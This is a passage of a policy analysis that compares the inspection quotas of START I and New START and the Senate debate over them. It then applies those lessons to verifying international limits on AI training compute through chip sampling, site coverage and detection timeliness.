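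An international inspectorate could in principle start an inspection itself, as the IAEA can with its special inspections, so that no government has to face the political consequences of requesting one. The OPCW has no similar power. Its Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026, when discussing Sudan, that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and that his staff could not act on their own initiative.

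## From START I to New START: fewer inspections that each covered more, 1991 to 2026

In the years when no government requested a chemical challenge inspection, the United States and Russia inspected each other every few weeks under two treaties on strategic nuclear weapons. These weapons are intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers. START I was signed in 1991, took effect in 1994, and expired in December 2009. New START replaced it in February 2011 and expired in February 2026. START I allowed each side 28 short-notice inspections a year, and New START allowed 18. In 2010, American senators argued over whether the lower number meant weaker verification.

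### START I's 28 inspections

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes three yearly inspection quotas under START I.

| Inspection | Yearly quota | Most visits to one site | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data update or suspect site | 15 in total | 2 | The declared number and type of weapons, or that a listed plant was not secretly assembling mobile missiles |
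| Warheads | 10 | 2 | That a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty assigned to its type |
| Formerly declared site | 3 | 2 | That a closed site was still closed |

A visit to a suspect site used up a data-update visit, much as a CFE challenge inspection used up a routine one. Inspectors could visit only the suspect sites on an agreed list, which had three for each side, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010).

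START I also allowed five kinds of inspection with no annual quota. Inspectors could check the initial data, visit new sites, confirm the elimination of weapons and confirm that sites had closed. After an exercise with mobile missiles, they could choose up to 40% of the bases involved and check that the missiles had returned. American monitors also stayed at the Votkinsk missile plant, where they had first been stationed under the INF Treaty.

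### How the number fell to 18

In July 2009, Presidents Obama and Medvedev told their negotiators to build on START I's verification system but make it simpler and cheaper. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* records the instruction, but its explanation of the new quotas gives no reason for the numbers.

New START had only two kinds of inspection. Each side could make ten *Type One* inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons (missiles in their launchers and bombers in service). It could also make eight *Type Two* inspections a year at places with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. Type Two inspections also covered former sites and weapons that the host said it had destroyed or converted.

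New START's numbers match START I's if each Type One inspection counts as both a warhead inspection and a data update. Both treaties then have ten warhead inspections and 18 others (15 + 3 in START I, 10 + 8 in New START). The negotiators may have started from this equivalence, or the treaty's supporters may have noticed it afterwards.

Comparing the two treaties' quotas leaves out the inspections that START I allowed without a quota. Under New START, visits to confirm that a missile had been destroyed counted toward the quota of eight Type Two inspections. The treaty included no new baseline inspections, because the United States already had 15 years of data on Russian sites. It also did not bring back the American monitors at the Votkinsk missile plant. The Bush administration had left them out of its 2008 proposal, and Russia rejected later American efforts to restore them, according to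 the Union of Concerned Scientists. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I, said the monitors dated from a time when Americans feared large numbers of spare missiles, which had "proven not to be a genuine worry". Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch for it.

### A Type One inspection

The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice of its team's arrival without saying where the team would go. Up to ten inspectors landed at one of two agreed points of entry, and within four hours they named the base they would inspect and the type of inspection.

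The host then had one hour to freeze the base by restricting work on warheads, the opening of silo doors, and the movement of missiles and of anything large enough to hold one. It had 24 hours to get the team to the base, compared with nine under START I. According to the American analysis, the longer limit allowed for safe transport and reduced the number of teams that arrived late because of bad weather.

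Before the team left the point of entry, the escorts had to say how many of the base's deployed weapons were present at the base. If fewer than 50% of its land-based missiles, 30% of its submarine missiles or 70% of its bombers were there, the team leader could choose another base or go home without the inspection counting against the quota. An inspection also didn't count if the inspecting country cancelled it because the host was late or had interrupted it for safety reasons. So a host could not use up the quota by emptying a base or causing delays.

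At a missile base, the escorts had to state how many warheads were on each deployed missile before they knew which one the inspectors wanted to see. They handed over the numbers in a written list during a briefing of no more than an hour, and the team leader then chose one missile for a warhead count. The leader could also choose one launcher that the host had declared empty. If it held a missile, the inspectors could count that missile's warheads too.

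Each warhead sits at the front of the missile inside its own *re-entry vehicle*, which protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. The host could cover each re-entry vehicle separately to hide its design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and use a radiation detector to confirm that other objects on the missile were not nuclear.

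The warhead count had no time limit. The team had up to 24 hours for the rest of the inspection, which included counting spare missiles and reading their identification numbers. Part of the team could do this work during the warhead count. Both sides then signed a report, and the inspectors could record anything still unclear. If the escorts could not explain an object or building, the inspectors could ask for a photograph.

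Inspectors learned less from visits to air bases. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Inspectors could choose three bombers and confirm that each carried the declared number of weapons, which was normally zero. Each visit used up one of the ten Type One inspections, even though inspectors did not check the warheads on any missile.

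### Limits on repeat visits

Each side could conduct only one inspection at a time in the other's territory, but this left plenty of time to use the full annual quota. If each visit took five days from landing to departure, 18 separate visits would take 90 days.

The limits on repeat visits mattered more. Each year, a country could make up to two Type Two inspections at the same site, but it could make a second Type One inspection at only two bases. Ten Type One inspections therefore had to cover at least eight bases.

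The United States had eight such bases, so Russia had to visit all of them to use its ten inspections. The Americans could therefore sometimes predict the last visit of the year. If Russia had made nine visits and had been to two bases twice, the tenth had to go to the only base it had not yet visited. Russia had 18 bases, so American inspectors always had several to choose from.

### The argument in the Senate

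In December 2010 James Inhofe, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, proposed tripling both of New START's quotas, to 30 Type One and 24 Type Two inspections a year. In his speech (*Amendment No. 4833*, Congressional Record, 2010), he compared the treaty's 18 inspections a year with 600 in 15 years under START I, or 40 a year.

The two figures measure different things. START I's quotas allowed at most 420 inspections in 15 years, so at least 180 of the 600 must have been of kinds that had no quota. The fair comparison is between the annual quotas, 28 and 18. But Inhofe was right that the total number of visits would fall sharply, because New START had dropped most of the inspections without a quota or moved them into the Type Two total.

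Inhofe mainly argued that verification matters more as arsenals shrink. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, had told the Senate in 1991 that the same uncertainty becomes a larger share of a smaller force. Inhofe gave the example of a country hiding one warhead, which would be 10% of an arsenal of ten but 50% of an arsenal of two.

The example doesn't clearly support more inspections. If the false item is on the list, an inspector who picks one item at random has a 10% chance of finding it among ten and a 50% chance among two. The same amount of cheating is more serious in a smaller force, but it is also easier to find. If the warhead is at an undeclared site, extra visits to declared bases are unlikely to help.

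Inhofe also objected to the longer travel time and to the new rules on destroyed weapons. Under START I, inspectors could watch the destruction, but under New START they normally saw only the remains. He feared that Russia could show inspectors the same debris several times. The treaty made this difficult for solid-fuel missiles, because the host had to report the identification numbers of the destroyed missiles and inspectors could read those numbers. The host also had to make at least half of the solid-fuel missiles it destroyed each year available for inspection.

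The next day Inhofe complained about unequal coverage, according to the Congressional Record. With ten Type One inspections each, the United States could visit an average Russian base about once every two years, while Russia could visit an average American base more than once a year. The INF Treaty's equal quotas had produced the same imbalance. Inhofe's amendment would have added visits without changing this imbalance.

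Other critics had broader doubts. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, considered the treaty a step backward in verification, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2010). The Heritage Foundation's *Senate Must Scrutinize Deeply Flawed New START Verification Measures* warned that Russia might far exceed the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by the end of the treaty's ten-year term, with some of the extra warheads undetected.

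John Kerry, who led the case for the treaty, replied that Russia would demand the same increase in its own inspections. An American base had to stop moving treaty weapons for about 24 hours before an inspection and for at least another day during it. On these figures, ten inspections a year would restrict the eight American bases for a total of about 20 days, and 30 inspections for about 60. Bases also had to protect secret information unrelated to the treaty.

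The administration judged the number of inspections by whether Russia could gain a military advantage by cheating. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, wrote that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating", because of the inspections and because American nuclear forces could survive an attack. A country that relies less on its ability to retaliate might reasonably want more inspections.

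The Senate rejected Inhofe's amendment 64 to 33 on 20 December, according to the State Department's *Senate defeats Inhofe START amendment 64-33* (2016), an email alert from that evening that the department later released. Two days later, the Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021).

### Whether coverage nearly doubled

Admiral Mike Mullen, then America's most senior military officer, said New START allowed "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year" as START I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) supports this by counting each Type One inspection as two START I inspections, which raises the annual total from 18 to 28. It also compares 35 Russian sites under New START with 70 sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under START I.

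The table tests the claim. The middle column applies START I's quota to the smaller number of sites.

| | START I, 70 sites | START I, 35 sites | New START, 35 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 28 | 28 | 18 |
| Visits per site | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Visits per site, with each Type One counted twice | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Coverage rises from 0.40 to 0.51 visits per site, or about 29%, if each Type One inspection is counted once, and doubles if each is counted twice. Counting them twice is a fair measure of how much inspectors check, but it overstates their chance of reaching a particular site, because both checks take place at the same base on the same trip.

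The choice of 70 sites makes an even bigger difference. Kerry gave that figure in 1992, when the Senate approved START I. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine later gave up their nuclear weapons, and Russia closed some of its own sites. If about 35 sites were left when START I expired, its quota by then allowed 0.80 visits per site. In that case, New START cut visits per site by more than a third compared with START I's last years and kept the number of checks about the same.

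Mullen's claim is therefore correct for START I's early years if each Type One inspection counts twice. Most of the improvement came from site closures, which would have raised coverage under the old quota too.

### How ten warhead counts can check hundreds of missiles

New START allowed each side up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so ten warhead counts a year covered only a small part of the force. But each country declared how many warheads were on each missile, so inspectors could check individual missiles without adding up the national total. If one missile carried more than its declared number, the declaration was false, regardless of that total.

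START I had used a cruder method that assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more than that number. The United States had more than 5,900 deployed warheads under these rules in July 2009, although the Pentagon said the real number was below 2,200. Russia could also have added warheads to a partly loaded missile without contradicting its declaration.

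Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists calculated the chance of catching a false declaration under New START, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. His method is the same as Koulik and Kokoski's for CFE inspections, with missiles in place of military units. The table extends his calculation to smaller violations and to Inhofe's 30 inspections. It assumes every visit is to a missile base.

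| Share of missiles with extra warheads | 10 counts, one year | 30 counts, Inhofe's proposal | 100 counts, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A country with 400 missiles that secretly put two extra warheads on 40 of them would gain 80 warheads, about 5% of the treaty limit. With ten inspections a year, it would have a 65% chance of being exposed in the first year. Inhofe's proposal would have raised this to 96%. The case for ten inspections depends on the judgement that 80 extra warheads would not matter much and that the country would have to take the same risk every year.

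The declaration covered the location of weapons as well as their warheads. The two countries exchanged a full database every six months and notified each other of changes in between. When a missile left its launcher for maintenance, for example, the country had to report it within five days. The two countries sent more than 2,300 notifications in about 15 months, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

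Each missile and bomber also had a *unique identifier*, a number that inspectors could read and compare with the database. If a country reported that a missile had gone to a repair plant, but inspectors later found it at another base and the country had sent no further notification, they would know the record was false without having to count any other missiles. The identifiers also made it harder to move one missile between sites and have inspectors count it twice.

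Each country used satellites to monitor the places its inspectors did not visit. From satellite images, it could count silos and submarines and watch for missiles leaving a factory, but it could not tell how many warheads a missile carried. Inspectors could check that number, but on only one missile at a time. The database let each country use both kinds of evidence to check the same set of claims.

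Even a correct warhead count was valid only for the day of the inspection. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, so a country could legally keep spare ones and load them onto its missiles later. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that the treaty did not track warheads after a country removed them from deployed launchers. Inspections could deter a country from keeping extra warheads on its missiles for years, but they offered much less protection against a sudden increase just before a war.

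### Using the quota

In 2011 each country used all 18 of its inspections, even though inspections could not begin until 60 days after the treaty took effect. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012) gives the figures as of 18 October 2012, about 70% of the way through the second treaty year.

| | Type One used, out of 10 | Type Two used, out of 8 | Total used, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
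| United States | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Russia | 7 | 5 | 12 |

At a steady pace, each country would have done about 13 inspections by then, so both were roughly on schedule. The United States had only one Type One inspection left for the last three and a half months. If Russia knew this, it could expect almost no further warhead counts before February.

By the American government's count, the two sides had made a total of 328 inspections when visits stopped in March 2020. The maximum for nine full treaty years was 324, and the tenth year had just begun. Both countries must therefore have used almost all their inspections, unlike the eastern countries that left a third of their CFE inspections of American sites unused.

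The quota reset every 5 February. Unused inspections did not carry over, so a country that made 15 inspections in one year could not make 21 in the next. This protected hosts from a sudden rush of visits and gave each side a reason to use its inspections before the year ended.

For a host country, 18 inspections a year meant one about every three weeks. *Russians are coming* (Williams, 2018) reports that the treaty office at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which operates land-based missiles, had to be ready all year because Russian inspectors could come at almost any time. Each American base received no more than two Type One inspections a year, so it spent far more time ready for inspectors than hosting them. A larger quota would have meant more days under restrictions, but much of the work of staying prepared would have been the same.

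### The end of inspections

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, but the extension did not restore the inspections they had missed. If unused inspections had carried over, each side would have had about 34 extra by February 2022. The hosts would probably have objected to so many visits, and both governments would still have had to agree to resume inspections.

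The United States and Russia failed to agree on restarting inspections in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When the United States tried to resume them that August, Russia temporarily exempted all its sites. It argued that Western visa rules, flight bans and other restrictions prevented its own inspectors from travelling and gave the Americans an unfair advantage. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could still travel. Russia then postponed a November meeting in Cairo where the treaty's joint commission was due to discuss the dispute. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of violating its obligation to allow inspections.

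Russia relied on a clause that let a host exempt sites in exceptional circumstances. According to the American analysis of the treaty, both sides had agreed that exemptions should be infrequent, for example when an air base was supporting a military operation or a natural disaster had damaged a site. Both examples concern individual sites, so exempting every site in the country over a travel dispute was a very broad use of the clause. Russia had some basis for demanding equal access, since the treaty gave both sides the same rights, but closing all its sites went well beyond fixing its inspectors' travel problems.

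Better drafting could have reduced this problem. The exemption clause could have limited the number of exempt sites or ended each exemption after a few weeks. The treaty could also have guaranteed flight routes and visas for inspectors during a political crisis. These changes would not have forced Russia to open its bases, but they would have made a refusal easier to identify as a violation.

On 21 February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty but said it would keep to the limits on weapons. Until then, the two countries had continued to exchange declarations, though neither could check them on site. Russia then stopped providing the regular data, and the United States later withheld its own in response, which ended most of the declarations.

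The size of the quota did not cause this. If the Senate had adopted Inhofe's amendment and Russia had accepted it, the two sides would have had the right to 108 inspections a year between them, but they would still have made none after March 2020. Inspections had also stopped for about 16 months after START I expired in December 2009, because New START had not yet taken effect.

In September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association. The proposal covered the limits on weapons, so by itself it would not have brought inspectors back. New START and its inspection rights expired on 5 February 2026. Over 15 years, the two sides used 328 of the 540 inspections the treaty allowed. Each can still watch the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but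 neither has been able to count the warheads on the other's missiles since 2020.

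## What inspections of AI compute must detect, and how quickly

New START inspectors mainly needed to check whether a missile carried its declared number of warheads, which they could do by looking at it on the day of the visit. Inspectors at an AI data center could count chips in much the same way, but they could not learn from the count what the chips had been used for the month before.

*Training runs* are the long computations that produce AI models. If governments agreed to ban runs above a certain size, inspectors would have to confirm that the declared chips were still in place and that nobody had used them for a prohibited run.

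### Counting chips and finding out what they did

AI chips have serial numbers, often burned into the hardware, which inspectors could compare with a register. As with missiles under New START, checking serial numbers would make it hard to fill a gap with chips from another site. A missing chip also stays missing until someone returns it, so a later visit can find a gap that an earlier one overlooked. If 1% of the chips are missing, 230 random checks give about a 90% chance of finding a gap, as they would for military units under the CFE Treaty.

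After a training run ends, the same chips sit in the same racks, so the hardware does not show that the run took place. Inspectors who arrived during a banned run might not recognise it either. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Electricity meters can show that a site is working hard, but Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. A visit can therefore reveal past use only if the chips or their operators kept records at the time and the owner could not alter them before the inspectors arrived.

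### How many sites there are and what they hold

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. In late 2026 it covered 99 of them, which together had 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. It measures computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. These are the five largest sites.

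| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The five sites make up 5% of the sites on Epoch AI's list but 28% of its power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the list at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If power is a fair guide to computing, the five sites hold about 13% of the world total, and that total is about 37 million H100-equivalents. The confidence interval alone gives a range of 22 million to 57 million for the total. The 37 million figure is consistent with Epoch AI's count of roughly 15 million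 H100-equivalents delivered by November 2025, since Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

Nobody outside the industry has a full list of the remaining sites. Epoch covers mostly American data centers and warns that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. A treaty's list of declared sites would probably have far more than 99 entries.

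AI computing capacity is more concentrated by owner than by location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the owner is often not the user. For example, Oracle owns the Abilene site and OpenAI uses it. The terms of such deals are often secret. Inspectors would need the owner to show them the chips and the tenant to explain what the chips had computed.

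Satellites cannot count the chips in a data center. Epoch's estimate of a site's power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, which is good for an estimate made from outside the site but far too coarse to reveal that a tenth of the chips are missing. The cooling equipment on the roof would look the same if they were missing.

### Shavit's method

Shavit proposed checking AI training by sampling chips. The method relies on special *firmware*, the low-level software that controls a chip. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's *weights* in its memory. Weights are the numbers that a model adjusts as it trains, so a copy can be used to identify the run. The owner stores the copy, and the firmware records a *hash*, a short code computed from it. If the owner altered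 the copy, it would no longer match the hash. The moments are random because an owner who could predict them could swap in false weights just before each one.

Inspectors later select chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hash. The owner must then produce the model weights that match the hash and a *training transcript*, a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspectors rerun short segments of the training on computers that both sides trust and check that the results are close to the recorded ones. They can learn from a genuine transcript how large the run was and what data went into it, without having to see the raw data.

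The equation gives s, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

- p is the desired chance of picking at least one chip that holds evidence.
- H is the size of run at which the rule applies, in operations (single calculations).
- a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
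- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.
- Tₘ is the monitoring period in days, the longest time after the end of a run in which inspectors want to detect it.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.

A run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would occupy 3,820 H100s at full speed for 30 days, which is 3.8% of a stock of 100,000. If each chip saves an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in that time, so about 3.6% of the stock would hold evidence of the run. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those chips, inspectors would need to check about 63 random chips a month.

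Shavit's table gives the number of samples a year for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days.

| Size of run in operations | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The published figures match an approximation that works when only a small share of the chips holds evidence. For 100,000 chips, the exact equation gives about 758 and 45 samples, rather than the published 771 and 60. The difference hardly matters compared with the main pattern, which is that checking a hundred times as many chips takes a hundred times as many samples, while larger runs are easier to find.

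The 90% assurance applies only to runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from before a run reached H doesn't prove that the run exceeded H, because the owner could have stopped there. Inspectors who want the same assurance for runs just above a legal limit of H must use H/2 in the equation, which roughly doubles the number of samples required.

The guarantee also covers only chips that use the logging firmware. Companies use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell which jobs the firmware should log. Some chips would have to be exempt, and a government could train a banned model on those. Checking the transcripts may be harder still. Researchers had already found ways to forge similar records, and Shavit left open the problem of finding a method that a determined government could not defeat.

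### What has changed since 2023

When Shavit wrote, a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations was a projection. By February 2025, xAI had trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, and the stock is now probably several times larger than that.

To catch a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations among 37 million H100-equivalents worldwide, inspectors would need about 286,000 samples a year. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 22,000. Shavit expected an inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips each, the smaller run would require about 286 inspectors and the larger one about 22. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021, by Shavit's count.

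A fixed number of samples quickly becomes less effective when the stock grows fast. If the samples give a 90% chance of detection today and the stock grows to 2.5 times its size each year, the chance falls to about 60% after one year and 31% after two.

The hardware has developed more slowly. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including proof of training and meters that count a chip's operations, are the least mature. By one estimate in the review, meters and similar on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner might be able to interfere with them. Software can recognise AI training from its use of power, memory and networks. It has reached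 95% accuracy at cooperative cloud providers, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

Most snapshots would also have nothing to do with a large training run. Denain and Wu (2026) show in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that even in research and development, most compute spending goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that companies never release. Under Shavit's scheme, the owner needs a transcript for every sampled snapshot, because inspectors cannot tell from a fragment of weights whether it came from a small run or a huge one. Most of the record-keeping would therefore be for lawful work.

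### Sampling chips and sampling buildings

Arms control treaties have nearly always set inspection quotas as a number of site visits, whereas Shavit's method sets a number of chips to check, and the two give different assurance. For example, a country might have a million chips divided equally among 20 sites and use 50,000 of them for a banned run, with a snapshot on each of those 50,000. Inspectors could check 50 chips chosen at random from the whole country, or choose three sites at random and check 17 chips at each.

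| Where the 50,000 chips are | Chance of detection, 50 chips from the whole country | Chance of detection, 17 chips at each of three sites |
|---|---|---|
| All at one site | 92% | 15% |
| 10,000 at each of five sites | 92% | 59% |
| 2,500 at each of 20 sites | 92% | 93% |

Both approaches require almost the same amount of checking, but only the national sample gives an assurance that doesn't depend on how the violator arranges the run. A government that knew inspectors were sampling buildings would put the whole run in one building.

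Even a small sample could use up many visits, because fifty chips drawn from the whole country would be spread across about 18 of the 20 sites. Shavit suggests sending the chosen chips to a neutral inspection centre instead, after the owner removes sensitive parts such as storage. Checking a whole rack of 72 chips would save very little, because the chips in a rack usually work on the same job, so all 72 provide little more evidence than one.

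Chip counts are an imprecise measure because chips differ in computing capacity. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A violator using these chips would need only 40% as many as with H100s for the same run, so a sample that gave every chip an equal chance of selection would be less likely to detect the run. The sample should be weighted by computing capacity. Sites should be weighted the same way, because an equal draw from Epoch's 99 sites would give Colossus 2 the same chance of a visit as the smallest site.

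### Training spread across several sites

A simple treaty rule might cover only data centers above a certain size. Developers already have a lawful reason to split training across sites, which could let them avoid such a rule. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and companies may do this more as single sites become too small for their plans.

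The definition of a site matters for the same reason the CFE Treaty needed a definition of an object of verification. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator, with 10 km as a rule of thumb for "nearby". On that basis, it lists Google's sites in Omaha, Nebraska, and in Council Bluffs, across the river in Iowa, separately. It puts them at about 140,000 and 160,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, treats them as a single cluster with several campuses. A rule for sites above 200,000 H100-equivalents would cover the cluster under the newsletter's definition but neither site under Epoch's.

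A limit in megawatts would also loosen over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. At those rates, a site just under the limit could hold about 40% more computing each year.

Several companies could also contribute a few chips each to a shared run, perhaps on their government's orders. An audit of one company would then find that a much smaller share of its chips was involved than the equation assumes. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from their combined stock, which requires many more samples. Monitoring by cloud providers does not solve the problem, because each provider sees only its own part of the run, and Ansari notes that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when the work is divided among providers.

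Lowering the size limit helps only until the violator divides the run further. Adding up each owner's chips across all sites would work better, if inspectors can also connect parts of a run that use different owners' chips. They could do this with the training transcript if it had to list every chip used.

### A candidate timeliness goal

The IAEA based its timeliness goals on the time a country would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the time between breaking the rule and having a finished model. Shavit's 30 days start when the training run ends, and by then the owner may have copied the weights to places inspectors can't trace. To prevent a violator from finishing the model, inspectors have to detect the violation in less time than the run takes.

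Companies have typically spent about three months on their largest training runs. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for Grok 3. Its list has no frontier model from after mid-2025. The length of frontier runs had been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch estimates that developers would do better to wait for improved chips and methods than to start a run longer than about nine months.

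These projects were lawful, so they had no need to finish before inspectors could detect them. The IAEA assumes that a violator has prepared everything in advance, and the equivalent assumption for AI is that the violator uses every available chip. The length of the run in days is then H / (n × a × u), where n is the number of chips and u is the share of their full speed that they achieve in practice. The table illustrates this for a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, with u at one third and the goal at half the length of the run, which leaves governments the other half to respond.

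| H100-equivalents used | Length of run | Illustrative goal |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 88 days | 44 days |
| 100,000 (about the size of Huawei's Horinger site in China) | 44 days | 22 days |
| 500,000 | 9 days | 4 days |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 3 days | 1.5 days |

The times in the last two rows are probably too short, because the formula assumes that a run can spread over any number of chips without losing efficiency. But training with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most frontier runs now use, could halve all the times. Even if a run on Colossus 2 took ten times as long as the table shows, a monthly visit could easily come too late. The model would already exist by then, although snapshots would make the run easy to prove, since by the same assumptions they would remain on about 380,000 chips.

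Removing chips takes longer, because the violator has to move and reinstall them before training starts. There seems to be no public measurement of how long this takes, but construction records offer a loose comparison. In 2024 xAI filled an empty appliance factory with 100,000 H100s in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. For Colossus 2, it installed about 200 MW of cooling less than six months after buying a warehouse, according to SemiAnalysis. Both projects included fitting out the building, whereas a government with a hidden hall ready would only have to unplug the servers, drive them there and reconnect them.

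Suppose it could do this for 50,000 chips in 14 days, an invented figure. The model would be finished after 102 days (14 + 88), so inspectors would have to notice the missing chips within about 51. If the hall still needed fitting out at xAI's pace, they would have about 105 days. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, the hall would draw only about 42 MW, well within the range where Epoch is more likely to miss a site. On these assumptions, checking serial numbers every month or two would be enough, but checking for banned runs at the largest sites would have to be almost continuous.

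The choice of legal limit affects the goal more than any detail about trucks does. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the formula above, Colossus 2 could reach that number in under six hours. If the limit were 3.8 × 10²⁷, the same site would need 90 days, and the goal would be 45 days. If the limit stays fixed while the largest site's capacity doubles every seven months, the goal halves every seven months. The IAEA never had this problem with plutonium, because turning it into weapon parts takes about as long in a large country as in a small one.

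Better evidence could replace most of the assumptions. Companies and governments could time the removal and reinstallation of a few thousand chips, including some in the newest liquid-cooled racks, perhaps during the practice inspections that Shavit recommended. Developers could confidentially tell a trusted body how long their 2026 runs take and how many chips they use. Engineers could measure how much efficiency a run loses when they double the chips or split the work between distant sites, which would show how realistic the last rows of the table are. Reserving half of the run for a response is a political guess, which governments could test only by rehearsing their response to an alarm.

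## Quota, facility frequency or continuous monitoring for AI data centers

Inspectors may have a month or two to notice missing chips, but only days to catch a banned training run at one of the largest sites. Governments could try to meet both deadlines with a national quota of inspections, a set frequency of visits for each class of site, or continuous monitoring with visits when something looks wrong. All three are hypothetical for data centers, and researchers who have proposed AI agreements have seldom specified how many visits there should be.

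### What the proposals say about visits

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe periodic inspections of data centers, permanently stationed inspectors, and challenge inspections. They call New START's 18 inspections a year "a suggestive precedent" because those visits were highly structured and involved counting specific hardware. They don't propose an inspection rate, and acknowledge that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training.

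In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. The owner could then record what the chips do and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with regular usage reports from the largest data centers and later adds inspections to compare the reports with the hardware and look for tampering. Both outlines explain what inspectors would check, but not how often they would visit.

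*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts even less weight on visits. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Periodic inspection is not one of the six, though someone would have to install and check the devices.

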